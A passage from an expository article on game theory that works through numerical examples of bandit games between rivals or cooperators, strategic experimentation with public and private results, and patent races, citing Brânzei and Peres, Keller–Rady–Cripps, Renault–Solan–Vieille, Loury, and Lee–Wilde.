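The table assumes Bob copies, but he might not want to at every λ. At p = 0.575 a self-interested Bob prefers copying, which earns him 1.771, to exploring alongside Alice in round one, which would earn him 1.756. Below about p = 0.565 he would rather explore in round one too. A cooperating pair near their threshold does better with one tester and one copier than with two testers. If both explored in round one, they would break even at p = 0.591 instead of 0.607, because the second test gives up as much immediate payoff as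 the first and adds less information.

### Patience and a small interest in one's own reward

The same accounting works in the endless discounted game. Let H be the expected discounted amount by which Alice's rewards after her first risky pull exceed what the safe arm would have paid in those rounds. Her own gain from exploring is H − (p − m). Bob receives the same later rewards one round late, so his gain is βH. Her utility changes by

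(1 + λβ)H − (p − m)

Alice gives up p − m once. A self-interested player counts the benefit H once, and a fully cooperative player counts it 1 + β times. A zero-sum player counts it only 1 − β times, which is the value of having it one round before Bob does.

As β approaches 1, H grows without limit for any p below M\*, but (1 − β)H stays bounded. That makes λ = −1 a special case for patient players. With a uniform prior and p = 0.65, strict rivals (λ = −1) never explore, however patient they are. Now suppose λ is above −1 and Alice uses the crude plan in which one pull decides between the arms for good. At β = 0.99, H is 0.825 and exploring pays against a copier at λ of about −0.82. At β = 0.999, H is 8.325 and exploring pays even at λ = −0.98.

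When λ = −0.9 and p is below M\*, a patient enough Alice gains by exploring, whether or not Bob copies her. Her utility is a tenth of her own total plus nine tenths of her margin over Bob. Whatever Bob does, he cannot average more per round than someone who knows from the start which arm is better, and a very patient Alice can come close to that average herself, as a lone player can. Her utility per round is then at least close to a tenth of the better arm's average reward, compared with a tenth of p if both players stay safe. The better arm averages more than p when p is below M\*, so for β close enough to 1 there is no equilibrium in which nobody explores.

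Two firms that care mostly about their lead but slightly about their own profit can therefore behave very differently from two that care only about their lead. How patient they must be for this to happen depends on how much they care about profit.

### Cooperating players test arms that a lone player would leave alone

At λ = 1 the two players maximise the sum of their rewards. They can agree on a plan before play starts, but afterwards they can only watch each other's moves. Brânzei and Peres prove in Theorem 3 that the players explore at some values of p above g, where a lone player would not.

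The proof uses the same copying strategy that beats the first explorer in the zero-sum game. At p = g, a lone player is indifferent between the arms, so Alice can explore without lowering her own expected total. Bob copies her and finishes ahead by β(g − m). In the zero-sum game his lead counts as her loss, but here it is a gain for the pair. With a uniform prior and β = 0.9, his lead is 0.9 × 0.203, or about 0.18.

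Because the gain is strictly positive at p = g, exploring still pays when p is a little higher. Raising p by δ makes two players who stay safe forever better off by 2δ/(1 − β) in total, so exploring remains the better plan at least as long as

δ < β(1 − β)(g − m)/2

In the example this margin is 0.009, so the pair explores up to at least 0.712. Brânzei and Peres state a smaller margin, β²w(1 − β)/4, which is only 0.0017 here, because they replace g − m with its lower bound βw/2.

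An explicit plan does slightly better than either. Alice pulls the risky arm until her first failure and then returns to the safe arm for good, while Bob copies her one round late. At p = 0.71, Alice ends 0.085 below what the safe arm would have given her and Bob ends 0.113 above it, so the pair gains 0.028 from a test that neither would run alone. The plan breaks even at about p = 0.717, but plans that tolerate an occasional failure may still gain at higher p.

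Cooperation doesn't justify testing everything. Proposition 1 imagines the best possible case, in which one player explores while the other stays safe, and from the next round both enjoy a risky arm worth M\* forever. Even this falls short of two players staying safe when

p > ((1 − β)m + 2βM\*)/(1 + β)

This ceiling is always below M\*. For a uniform prior and β = 0.9 it is 0.974, which is loose because it assumes the untested arm is perfect. Replacing M\* with the average reward of a player who knows which arm is better, (1 + p²)/2, lowers it to 0.813. The cooperating pair's true threshold in this example is therefore between 0.717 and 0.813.

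Brânzei and Peres prove a similar result for a fixed number of rounds. In a long game, cooperating players still explore when p exceeds the lone player's threshold by less than about (M\* − m)/4 divided by the number of rounds. This margin shrinks as the game gets longer because the lone player's threshold approaches M\*, leaving little room above it.

### Self-interested players wait, but not forever

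At λ = 0 each player would prefer that the other run the test. In the three-round example, the copier gains 0.046 and the explorer only 0.029. If each waits for the other, nobody explores and neither gains.

Brânzei and Peres show that this standoff cannot last when p is below g. In any Nash equilibrium, each player explores with positive probability, because a player who never explored would earn only the safe arm's reward and could earn more by playing as if there were no rival. Brânzei and Peres also prove that, with probability 1, at least one player eventually explores (Theorem 4, part 1).

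A lone player can earn more than p per round on average by exploring, so each player must expect at least that much in equilibrium. If exploration in the next k rounds were very unlikely, both players would almost certainly earn p in each of them, and for large k, discounting would make later payoffs too small to raise the average enough. The chance that someone explores within k rounds must therefore exceed some fixed amount. The same reasoning applies to each later block of k rounds, so the probability that nobody has explored falls exponentially.

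The guarantee is weak about how soon someone explores. With a uniform prior, β = 0.9 and p = 0.6, a lone player can average at least 0.62 per round. The proof then guarantees only a 4% chance that someone explores in the first 44 rounds, and the same chance in each later block of 44. The players may well start much earlier, but the proof doesn't show this.

By part 2 of the theorem, if p is between the strict rivals' threshold and g, both players earn strictly more in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium than they would alone. In such an equilibrium, the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and their strategies remain optimal after every history, including those that would not occur in equilibrium. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out, such as Bob threatening to stay on the safe arm forever unless Alice explores at once, even though this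 would lower his own payoff.

Suppose Alice earned only as much as a lone player in equilibrium. Brânzei and Peres have her switch to playing safe until Bob explores, then playing from the next round on as she would against him in the zero-sum game. Since p is above the strict rivals' threshold, a player who explores alone expects to lose that game, so Alice finishes ahead of Bob on average if he explores and level with him if he doesn't. They argue that Bob still earns at least as much as a lone player, which he can do only by exploring. Alice would then earn more than a lone player, so the original strategies cannot have been an equilibrium.

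The weak step is the one about Bob's total. In equilibrium, his strategy is a good reply to what he expects Alice to do, but it may not be a good reply once she does something else. If he expects her to explore first, he may keep waiting, and then neither explores. The three-round game has an equilibrium of this kind. At p = 0.575, with self-interested players, Alice explores, Bob copies, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Bob first pulls the risky arm in the last round, too late for Alice to learn from it, so she earns 1.754, exactly a lone player's total, even though p lies between that game's zero-sum and lone-player thresholds. Waiting wouldn't help her, because Bob would wait too.

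In the infinite-horizon game, the explorer probably gains. Once Bob has joined Alice on the risky arm, he gets results of his own and leaves if they are bad enough, which gives her useful information. But this argument differs from the paper's and needs its own proof.

If the theorem holds, two self-interested players in this range cannot always make the same moves in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If they did, neither could learn from watching the other, and neither could earn more than a lone player.

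At or above g, two self-interested players who always stay safe are in equilibrium, since neither can learn from the other and neither would explore alone. Brânzei and Peres leave open whether there are also equilibria in which such players explore. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) suggests that there are. In a version of the model where players take turns, it finds that self-interested players can keep testing at beliefs where a lone player would have stopped. But each self-interested player can secure p per round by staying safe, so both will accept exploration only if the pair earns at least 2p per round, which is impossible above the cooperating pair's threshold.

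The next table shows the three cases for a uniform prior and β = 0.9. In the middle row, equilibria with and without exploration might both exist for values between the two figures.

| Weight on the rival's payoff, λ | Players explore when p is below | Nobody explores when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| 0 | 0.703 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.813 |

### Does a lead last?

A player who explores alone and stops too soon can settle on the worse arm for good. Two players who learned separately could therefore settle on different arms, and one would earn more than the other in every later round. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether players eventually settle on the same arm.

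In *Mutual observability and the convergence of actions*, Aoyagi (1998) gave a partial answer for two or more players who see each other's moves but not each other's results. If the success probabilities of the two arms differ by a fixed margin, all players settle on the same arm with probability 1 in any Nash equilibrium. The margin matters because a player can detect a gap of known size in a predictable number of pulls, but an arbitrarily small gap could take arbitrarily long to detect.

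Brânzei and Peres drop the margin requirement when there is one safe and one risky arm. Their Theorem 9, for self-interested players, and Theorem 10, for strict rivals, assume only that the prior puts no weight on the risky arm being exactly as good as the safe one.

Suppose both players are self-interested and Alice pulls the risky arm infinitely often. Her observed success rate then converges to the arm's true success probability. After k pulls, the chance that the observed rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²), which is about 1.3% for 1,000 pulls and an error of 0.05. She will not keep pulling the risky arm if she is nearly sure it is worse than the safe one, so if she continues, it is almost certainly better. Bob sees her continue, reaches the same conclusion and joins her. If neither player pulls the risky arm infinitely often, both end on the safe arm.

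Most of the proof deals with success probabilities very close to p, where Alice takes a long time to tell the arms apart. Comparing the risky arm's observed success rate with p can also mislead her. Brânzei and Peres give the example of a safe arm with p = 0.7 and a risky arm whose success probability is either below 1/4 or above 3/4, with all values in those ranges equally likely. If 65% of her risky pulls have succeeded, a value just above 3/4 is far more likely than any value below 1/4, so Alice should stay on the risky arm even though its observed success rate is below 0.7.

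Strict rivalry adds another complication, because a player might avoid the better arm so as not to provoke a harmful reply. Suppose the risky arm is worse and both players keep pulling it forever. Eventually each is nearly certain that it is worse. Either could then switch to the safe arm for good, earn more immediately, and be almost sure of not falling behind afterwards. A player who stays must therefore expect a future advantage over the other large enough to make up for the immediate loss. But both players cannot expect such an advantage in a zero-sum game, because one player's expected advantage is the other's disadvantage.

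If Alice alone keeps pulling the worse arm, she falls behind and would do better to stop. If the risky arm is better and Bob keeps returning to the safe one, he must expect to make up the loss later, and Alice can prevent that by staying on her current arm.

Once the players have settled, their expected rewards are equal in every round, so neither can keep gaining by being on a better arm. A lead in total reward can still last, but it arose earlier, from the reward given up in testing and the short delay before copying.

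Brânzei and Peres point out that the players may settle on the wrong arm. With a uniform prior, β = 0.9 and p = 0.65, strict rivals both play the safe arm from the start and never leave it, even though the risky arm is better in 35% of cases.

Renault and colleagues reach a similar result in their turn-taking model, where both players eventually leave the risky arm if it is bad. They had to rule out the possibility that two unlucky players encourage each other forever, each taking the other's persistence as a sign of success. If that happened, each player would come to expect the other to continue whatever the results, so the other's persistence would no longer be informative. The player's own failures would then weigh more and more, and the player would stop.

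A more general result covers games in which players affect each other only through what they learn. In *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009) prove that all motives for experimentation eventually disappear in such games, and they give conditions under which the players end up in agreement. They corrected the condition for one of their results in *Corrigendum to "Informational externalities and emergence of consensus"* (2024). Bandit games with self-interested players belong to this class, but games between strict rivals don't, because each player's utility depends directly on the other's reward. Theorem 10 therefore needs its own proof.

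### Players who never settle

For λ above 0 or below −1, Brânzei and Peres construct equilibria in which one player switches between the arms forever. Both constructions use a risky arm with a known success probability higher than the safe arm's, so the players have nothing to learn, and the switching comes entirely from how they value each other's rewards.

Proposition 2 covers λ above 0. Suppose the better arm pays 0.7, the worse one pays 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.9. Bob uses the worse arm every fifth round, and Alice always uses the better one unless Bob skips a visit, in which case she moves to the worse arm forever. Bob's visits lower his payoff by about 0.49 over the whole game. Alice's punishment would lower hers by 1.8, and because λ = 1 he counts her loss as fully as his own, so he keeps making the visits. In general, this threat keeps Bob visiting if β is above 1/(1 + λ) and the visits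 are far enough apart.

Alice's threat isn't credible because carrying it out would lower both players' payoffs, and she cares about both. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium would exclude it. So the proposition doesn't rule out that players with λ above 0 settle on the same arm in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Proposition 3 covers λ below −1, where a player would give up some reward to make the rival lose slightly more. This time it is a perfect equilibrium. At λ = −2, if both players move from the worse arm to the better one, each gains 0.2 per round but loses 0.4 because the other gains too, so both prefer staying on the worse arm together. Suppose Bob takes the better arm every fourth round, Alice never does, and any departure from this pattern sends both to the better arm permanently.

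Just before one of Bob's good pulls, tolerating the pattern lowers Alice's utility by about 1.05 compared with a Bob who always uses the worse arm. Breaking the pattern would lower it by 1.60, even though she would move first, so she tolerates it. The threat is credible because each player's best reply to a rival who always uses the better arm is to use it too. The construction works whenever β²|λ| is above 1, again provided the good pulls are far enough apart.

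Brânzei and Peres prove that players settle when λ is −1 or 0. For values in between, they neither prove that players settle nor give an example of endless switching.

### Several risky arms, and the values of λ in between

Much less is known about games with more than one risky arm. Brânzei and Peres attribute to Rothschild the conjecture that self-interested players still settle on the same arm. They credit Aoyagi with stating it explicitly and proving it for two arms when each prior allows only finitely many success probabilities. Whether strict rivals settle on the same arm is also an open question. It is also unknown whether either kind of player could choose among several risky arms by comparing a single number for each, as a lone player can with the Gittins index.

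No one has shown that the exploration threshold always rises with λ. It rises across the three values of λ that Brânzei and Peres study, at least in the example with a uniform prior and β = 0.9. It also rises against a rival who always copies, because (1 + λβ)H increases with λ whenever H is positive. But changing λ also changes what the rival wants to do. A rival who cares more about the explorer may do some of the testing, which gives the explorer less reason to test alone. A proof would have to show that such responses never reverse the effect.

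## What happens when players take turns and care only about their own payoff?

In what economists call strategic experimentation, all players face the same risky arm, each collects only their own rewards, and they affect one another only through what they learn. A self-interested player therefore loses nothing when a rival copies a discovery, and may even gain, because the copier's pulls produce more evidence.

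Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit to many players and identified two opposing effects on exploration. The first is free-riding, where a player explores less because a rival's exploration supplies the information. The second is the encouragement effect. If others will explore more once the evidence looks better, a player has a reason to explore now to bring that exploration forward.

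### When one success settles the question

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the problem by assuming that the risky arm is either good or bad. Only a good arm yields payoffs, which arrive at random times, so a single payoff proves that the arm is good. One of their examples is a group of oil companies deciding whether to drill at a new site or stay at an old one with a known yield. Every company sees the others' choices and results, so they all hold the same belief b, the probability that the new site is good. This belief falls gradually while nobody strikes oil and jumps to 1 at the first strike.

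Suppose the old site pays s per year, a good new site pays G per year on average, strikes at a good site arrive at rate α per year, and companies discount at rate r. (Keller and colleagues write λ for the strike rate.) A lone company that drills at the new site gives up s − bG per year. In return it has a chance αb per year of a strike, which raises its income by G − s forever, a gain worth (G − s)/r today. It should stop when the two are equal:

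s − bG = αb(G − s)/r

The solution to this equation is the lone player's cut-off belief. If G is twice s, r is 0.1 and a good site yields a strike every five years on average (α = 0.2), the cut-off is 0.25. A company that looked only at current income would stop at 0.5. Two companies that pooled their income would count the gain twice and drill until the belief fell to 1/6.

Keller and colleagues look for equilibria in which each company can divide its effort between the sites and bases its choice only on the shared belief. In the only such equilibrium where both companies behave alike, they drill the new site full time until the belief falls to about 0.434. Each spends 15% of its effort there at a belief of 0.35 and 3% at 0.30. Both stop at 0.25, the same belief at which one company would stop alone.

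Drilling for 5.5 company-years without a strike lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.25, whether one company does the work or ten share it. The cooperating pair would drill for 8.0 company-years without a strike before giving up. If the site is good, the self-interested companies abandon it with probability 1/3 and the cooperating pair with probability 1/5.

### Why the players have to swap roles

A lone player explores above some cut-off belief and stops below it. Keller and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which all players use a cut-off.

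A company that leaves the drilling to its rival earns the safe income plus the value of what the rival's drilling reveals. Drilling too would reveal just as much again, but cost it s − bG. So it should join in only if its surplus over the safe income exceeds that cost. When b is near 0.25, the surplus is almost zero and the cost is half the safe income, so the companies won't drill together.

Suppose Alice's company stops first and Bob's drills alone until the belief falls to 0.25. Alice free-rides while Bob drills alone, so her surplus is larger than his. At more optimistic beliefs, both surpluses are larger and drilling costs less. Alice's surplus exceeds the cost above a belief of 0.409, and Bob's above 0.436. Between these beliefs, Alice wants to drill whatever Bob does, and Bob prefers to let her. Bob therefore rests at 0.42 but drills at 0.35, so he is not using a cut-off strategy.

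So the companies must swap roles at least once. In this example both drill when the belief is above 0.436, Alice drills alone from there down to 0.409, and Bob drills alone from 0.409 down to 0.25. Even in this equilibrium, the least equal of the turn-taking ones, the companies earn more on average than when they behave alike, at every belief between 0.25 and 0.434. At 0.35 one company drills full time, whereas two companies that behave alike together do less than a third as much drilling. The total amount of drilling is the same, but the turn-takers finish it sooner. Companies that share the burden more evenly do better still, because both keep drilling together down to a lower belief.

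Any finite schedule of turns ends at the lone player's cut-off, because nobody will drill after the last turn, so whoever has it faces a lone player's choice. Keller and colleagues avoid this with an infinite sequence of ever shorter turns. A company that skips its turn leaves the belief too high for the other's turn to begin, which lowers its own payoff. The companies can then come close to the cooperative amount of drilling, though they still drill too slowly. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2020), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, call these equilibria a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when players move at fixed intervals.

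This model has no encouragement effect. A company can get others to drill later only by striking oil, and after a strike it has nothing left to learn from them. In Bolton and Harris's model, rewards are noisy and beliefs move up and down in tiny steps. A slightly good result makes the others explore a little longer, and what they find is still useful to the player who started.

Hörner and colleagues also show that free-riding depends on the assumption that players react only to the shared belief. If players can remember who shirked, they can threaten to stop exploring permanently. With noisy rewards and short intervals between moves, this threat is enough to support fully efficient exploration. It fails when one success is conclusive, because the threat matters to a shirker only if the others' next tests might succeed, and after a success everyone wants the risky arm regardless of who shirked.

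### Private results with cheap talk

When results are private, players can try to exploit what others don't know. Two papers with the same title study this case. In the first, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) let players exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can check. Players move at the same time in each round, and one success again proves that the arm is good.

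If results are public, players stop exploring at the same cut-off as a lone player in every equilibrium, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. If results are private, they can reach the best outcome available to a pair that always acts alike, provided the success probability is not too high and they start out optimistic enough. They can do this with a message that takes only two values.

Heidhues and colleagues explain in a 2012 working-paper version why the messages are believable. A player who has had a success knows that the arm is good and doesn't care what the other believes, so they have no reason to hide the success. A player who falsely announces a success convinces the other to pull the risky arm forever, whatever its results. The other's moves then reveal nothing, so the liar loses a source of information.

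Hiding results temporarily also reduces free-riding. Suppose a good arm succeeds on one pull in five, the average gain from pulling a good arm equals the average loss from pulling a bad one, β is 0.9, and both players start with a belief of 0.8 that the arm is good. The best joint plan has both pull for seven rounds and then compare results. Before the seventh round, a player who has failed six times has a belief of 0.512, so another pull still has a positive expected payoff. If the players had shared their twelve failures, their belief would be 0.216, and each would want the other to pull next.

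The 2012 version also contains a harsher way of preventing free-riding. A player who sees the other pause takes this as proof that the other has succeeded, and pulls forever without sending any more messages, which leaves the player who paused with nothing to learn. The paper concedes that such beliefs may not be fully convincing, since a player who has succeeded has no reason to pause. It therefore also constructs an equilibrium in which a pause counts as evidence of failure.

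### Taking turns without talking

Renault, Solan and Vieille wrote the second *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, which dates from December 2025, and gave it a slightly different title when they revised it in 2026. It uses the turn-taking model mentioned earlier, in which Alice moves first in every round, results are private and nobody can send messages. The safe arm pays nothing and the risky arm has a cost per pull. A bad arm never succeeds, and a good one succeeds with probability π on each pull. (They write λ for this probability, while Heidhues and colleagues also use π.)

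Rounds matter because players who could switch arms instantly could send coded messages through their choices.

Suppose a pull costs 7, a success pays 20, and both π and β are 0.7. A good arm gains 7 per pull on average, and a bad one loses 7. At belief b, one more pull has an average net cost of 7 − 14b. It succeeds with probability 0.7b, and the player then gains an average of 7 per round from the next round on, which is worth about 16.3 today. So a lone player breaks even on the pull at b = 0.275.

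Now suppose Alice has tested the arm and failed, and Bob has just played safe. A player who had succeeded would never go back to the safe arm, so Alice knows that Bob has had no success either. If she plays safe too, testing ends. But if Bob expects her to stop after a failure, another pull from her will pass for proof of success, as described earlier, and draw him into a test of his own. She then pays for one test and learns from two, although she hears about Bob's result a round late, when he either repeats the risky arm or drops it. This is worthwhile if

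7 − 14b < 0.7b × 16.3 × (1 + 0.7 × 0.3)

The last bracket adds the value of Bob's test, which matters only if Alice's test fails (probability 0.3 if the arm is good) and comes a round later (a factor of 0.7). This lowers the break-even belief from 0.275 to 0.251, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off. When the belief is between these two values, Alice would not test the arm for her own information alone, but she would test it to get Bob to test it too.

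The effect resembles Bolton and Harris's, in which good results make others more optimistic, except that here a player can encourage the other by hiding a bad result. In equilibrium the other player allows for this, so a pull is convincing only when bluffing isn't worthwhile. For example, suppose the players start with a belief of 0.45 that the arm is good. In one equilibrium, Alice tests once, Bob tests once, and each then stops unless one of them has succeeded. After a failure, Alice's belief is 0.197, too low for a bluff to be worthwhile, so if she pulls again in round two, Bob can conclude that the arm is good.

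Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, study two players whose results are private and who cannot return to the risky arm after leaving it. If the players' arms tend to be good or bad together, both quit at the cut-off a lone player would use. A rival's exit is bad news that only strengthens a player's wish to leave, so the chance of seeing it gives no reason to stay longer. A player also cannot bluff a rival into returning after the rival has left.

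### Too much testing

Renault and colleagues compare how many tests the players make if every test fails. In any Nash equilibrium with private results, they make at least as many tests as with public results. A player who sees the other keep pulling thinks the other may have succeeded, and so is more hopeful than someone who had seen all the failures.

A sharper result covers equilibria in which players don't randomise and nobody believes that a successful player would return to the safe arm. If the starting belief is above the lone player's cut-off and the jointly optimal number of tests is N, the players make at least N − 2 and at most 2N tests.

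Both limits come from the encouragement cut-off. The lower limit holds because testing doesn't end until the players' belief has fallen below that cut-off, and at most two further failures separate it from the cut-off a planner would use for the pair. The upper limit holds because a player who has not been convinced of a success is never more hopeful than their own failures justify. Each player therefore stops after at most the number of failures needed to reach the encouragement cut-off, which is never more than N. Each of the two players can make that many tests without knowing that the other has failed too.

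In the example where π and β are both 0.7, a planner would stop at a belief of 0.179. The table shows how many tests the players run if every test fails, for three starting beliefs at which each player can follow the simple rule of pulling as long as their own belief is at least 0.251. The figures come from Renault and colleagues' formulas.

| Starting belief | Public results | Joint optimum | Private results |
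|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.92 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, Bob makes the sixth test after two failures of his own, when his belief is 0.509. The test is still worth making on its own, so he makes it even though he will learn from Alice's next move how her three tests went. If he knew that all five earlier tests had failed, his belief would be under 0.03. The pattern continues as starting beliefs get closer to 1. When the optimum is 11 tests, the players can make 20, so the limit of twice the optimum can't be improved.

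The finding that players never test too little has a narrower basis. An allowance of two tests is small when the optimum is 50, but in the first row of the table it allows for no testing at all. The result also covers only equilibria without randomisation, and when players are patient, no such equilibrium exists at some starting beliefs unless π is close to 1. For one of these cases, Renault and colleagues construct a randomised equilibrium in which the players make one, two or three tests while the optimum is two, so they sometimes stop too soon.

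Players can test even more in equilibrium if they are allowed to hold less plausible beliefs. The December 2025 version contains Nash equilibria in which the players test well past the lone player's cut-off because each will reveal their results only at the end, and anyone who stops early doesn't get to see the other's results. In the most extreme of these examples, the players make about 2.3 times the optimal number of tests.

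### Who gains from moving second?

With public results and a starting belief of 0.45, the players test only once, and each would rather the other did it. If Alice tests in round one, her expected total is 4.45, the same as if she were alone. Bob sees the result before his first move and expects 7.35. If Alice waits and Bob tests, he expects 4.45 and she expects 5.15.

Private results make the split more even. Both players test in round one, and Alice expects 5.53 while Bob expects 5.99. His payoff is higher because Alice's move in round two reveals her result before he chooses again, but she can't act on his result until round three. Together they earn 11.51, less than the 11.80 they would earn if results were public and Alice made the only test. Two tests is the optimal number, but Bob makes his without knowing whether Alice's has already succeeded.

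In Brânzei and Peres's zero-sum game, the copier also gains by acting second, but mainly because only the explorer gives up payoff to make the first test. Because the game is zero-sum, the copier's lead lowers the explorer's payoff by the same amount, which deters exploration.

A self-interested Alice doesn't mind finishing 0.46 behind Bob, because his test raises her expected total from 4.45 to 5.53. If she were a strict rival, the same moves would give her a utility of −0.46, and she would prefer that neither of them had pulled the risky arm.

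## When only the first to succeed is paid, does a rival speed up the search?

In the bandit games discussed so far, a player who finds a good arm cannot stop the other from using it. A patent can block a rival for a time, so a firm that expects to be shut out if it comes second has a reason to hurry. Economists study this in models of patent races. In the classic version, the firms know that the project is feasible, so someone will succeed if the search goes on long enough, and only the date is uncertain.

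Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that each firm spends less on research as more rivals join the race. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper with the same main title, changed one assumption, about when firms pay for their research, and found that each firm spends more as rivals join. Their version is easier to start with.

### What winning now is worth

A firm chooses a success rate x, and its rival's rate is y. Over any short stretch of time, the firm's chance of success is x times the length of the stretch, however long it has already searched. At x = 0.5 per year, a firm searching alone takes two years on average. Searching at rate x costs c(x) per year, which the firm pays until either firm succeeds. The first to succeed receives the winner's prize V, and the other receives the loser's payoff ℓ, which can be positive, zero or negative. The interest rate is r.

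Let U be the value of the firm's place in the race while nobody has succeeded. The firm expects xV + yℓ − c(x) per year. The race ends at rate x + y and interest shrinks later payments at rate r, so the race lasts for 1/(r + x + y) discounted years on average. Therefore

U = [xV + yℓ − c(x)] / (r + x + y)

A firm that succeeds now exchanges U for V, so its gain from winning now is

V − U = [rV + y(V − ℓ) + c(x)] / (r + x + y)

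The term rV is the interest the firm loses each year it waits for the prize. The term y(V − ℓ) is the risk per year that the rival wins, multiplied by what the firm would then lose. The last term is the firm's research spending, which stops when the race ends.

The firm raises its search rate x until the marginal cost equals V − U, the marginal gain from a higher chance of success. If c(x) = x²/2, the marginal cost is x, so the firm searches at x = V − U.

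### When a faster rival raises effort

A firm's position would be worth (xV − c(x))/(r + x) if it searched alone at rate x. With a rival, U is the average of that value and ℓ, weighted by r + x and y respectively, so U moves closer to ℓ as the rival searches faster.

Let U₀ be the value of a lone firm that searches at its best rate. If ℓ is below U₀, being in the race is worth more to the firm than ℓ, because it could always keep searching as it would alone. A faster rival then lowers U, which raises V − U, so the firm searches harder. If ℓ is above U₀, being beaten is worth more than any search plan. A faster rival then raises U, so the firm slows down. If ℓ equals U₀, the firm searches exactly as it would alone, whatever the rival does.

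In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) compares ℓ with U, the value of staying in the race, and calls the race a preemption game if ℓ is below U and a waiting game if ℓ is above it. Comparing ℓ with U₀ gives the same result because U always lies between ℓ and U₀.

Suppose V = 1, r = 0.1 and searching at rate x costs x²/2. For a lone firm, U₀ = 1 − x, and the formula for U reduces to x² + 0.2x − 0.2 = 0. The firm therefore searches at a rate of 0.358, which gives U₀ = 0.642 and an expected time to success of 2.8 years.

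Now suppose a rival enters at the same rate of 0.358, and the loser gets nothing. The firm's best reply is 0.603. The rival's best reply to that is 0.676, and the replies continue to rise until both firms search at 0.696. For other values of ℓ, the rate at which each firm's search is the best reply to the other's solves

1.5x² + (ℓ − 0.9)x − 0.1 = 0

| Loser's payoff, ℓ | Each firm's rate, x | Value of each firm's place, U | Average years to discovery |
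|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.317 | −0.317 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.7 |
| 0.642 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.773 | 2.2 |
| lone firm | 0.358 | 0.642 | 2.8 |

A loser's payoff of −1 could describe a firm whose existing business would collapse if its rival got the new product first. Each firm's position then has a negative value, and both would be better off if neither had started. But if one firm stops while its rival continues at 1.317, its position is worth −0.929, because it will almost certainly lose 1 within a couple of years. If both stopped, either could restart alone and have a position worth 0.642, so an informal truce wouldn't hold.

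When ℓ = 1, the loser gains as much as the winner, and each firm searches more slowly than it would alone. The discovery still arrives sooner than with a lone firm, because two firms are looking for it.

### Why a faster search can be worth less

When the loser gets nothing (ℓ = 0), two racing firms make the discovery about four times as fast as a lone firm, but their combined payoff, net of research spending, is 0.608, compared with 0.642 for the lone firm. Getting the prize sooner raises its discounted value by 0.151, from 0.782 to 0.933, but discounted research spending rises by 0.185, from 0.140 to 0.325.

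A single owner of both firms would run each at 0.270 and make 0.730 in total. Splitting the search between two laboratories helps because costs rise more than proportionally with speed. In a race, though, part of each firm's gain from searching harder is a prize that the other firm would have won, which adds nothing to the total.

The next table compares the race with the best joint plan at each value of ℓ.

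| Loser's payoff, ℓ | Rate in the race | Best joint rate | Total value in the race | Best joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.317 | 0 | −0.635 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.696 | 0.270 | 0.608 | 0.730 |
| 0.642 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 1.283 | 1.283 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.400 | 1.546 | 1.600 |

In the top row, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so a joint owner wouldn't search at all. In the bottom row, a discovery pays both firms and each counts only its own payment, so they search too slowly. Doraszelski proves that in this model the firms always search too fast if ℓ is below U and too slowly if ℓ is above it.

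When the losers get nothing, adding rivals increases the waste. The total falls to 0.572 with three firms and 0.553 with four. Loury identifies two sources of waste. For any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending affects the others' chances. If entry is free, too many firms also join. Both conclusions still hold under Lee and Wilde's change to the model.

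These totals count only what the firms earn, but consumers usually gain from a new product too, and other firms learn from it. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median rate of return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm. A race that is too fast for the firms may therefore be about right for society as a whole. Doraszelski also mentions evidence that the private prize can exceed the social one, for example when firms surround one invention with patents to block improvements by others.

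### Paying at the start or along the way

In Loury's model, a firm pays for its whole research programme at the start, and the amount sets its success rate. In Lee and Wilde's, it keeps paying until the race ends. An extra rival lowers the firm's chance of winning in both models, but in Lee and Wilde's it also shortens the time the firm has to pay.

The next table applies both assumptions to the example, with V = 1, ℓ = 0 and r = 0.1. In the last column, a firm pays x²/2 once at the start instead of every year.

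| Number of firms | Each firm's rate, paying as it goes | Each firm's rate, paying at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.425 |

In this example, a lone firm searches harder when its first rival enters, even when both pay at the start, and Loury's decline appears only from the third firm on. In Loury's formula, a slightly faster rival raises a firm's spending if the firm's own rate x is above r + y, where y is the rival's rate, and lowers it otherwise. A lone firm faces y = 0, so its rate may well be above r + y, but a firm with an equal rival has x = y, so its rate must be below r + y.

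In both models, the discovery comes sooner with more firms, though Loury needs a stability condition to prove it. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, considers the running cost more realistic because a firm that has lost the race can stop spending. Her model lets firms vary their research over time until a final date, when they abandon the project. With perfect patent protection, more rivals make each firm search harder, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

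All these models make the strong assumption that past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. When firms can get ahead or fall behind, their incentives can change a great deal.

### Stand-alone and pre-emption incentives

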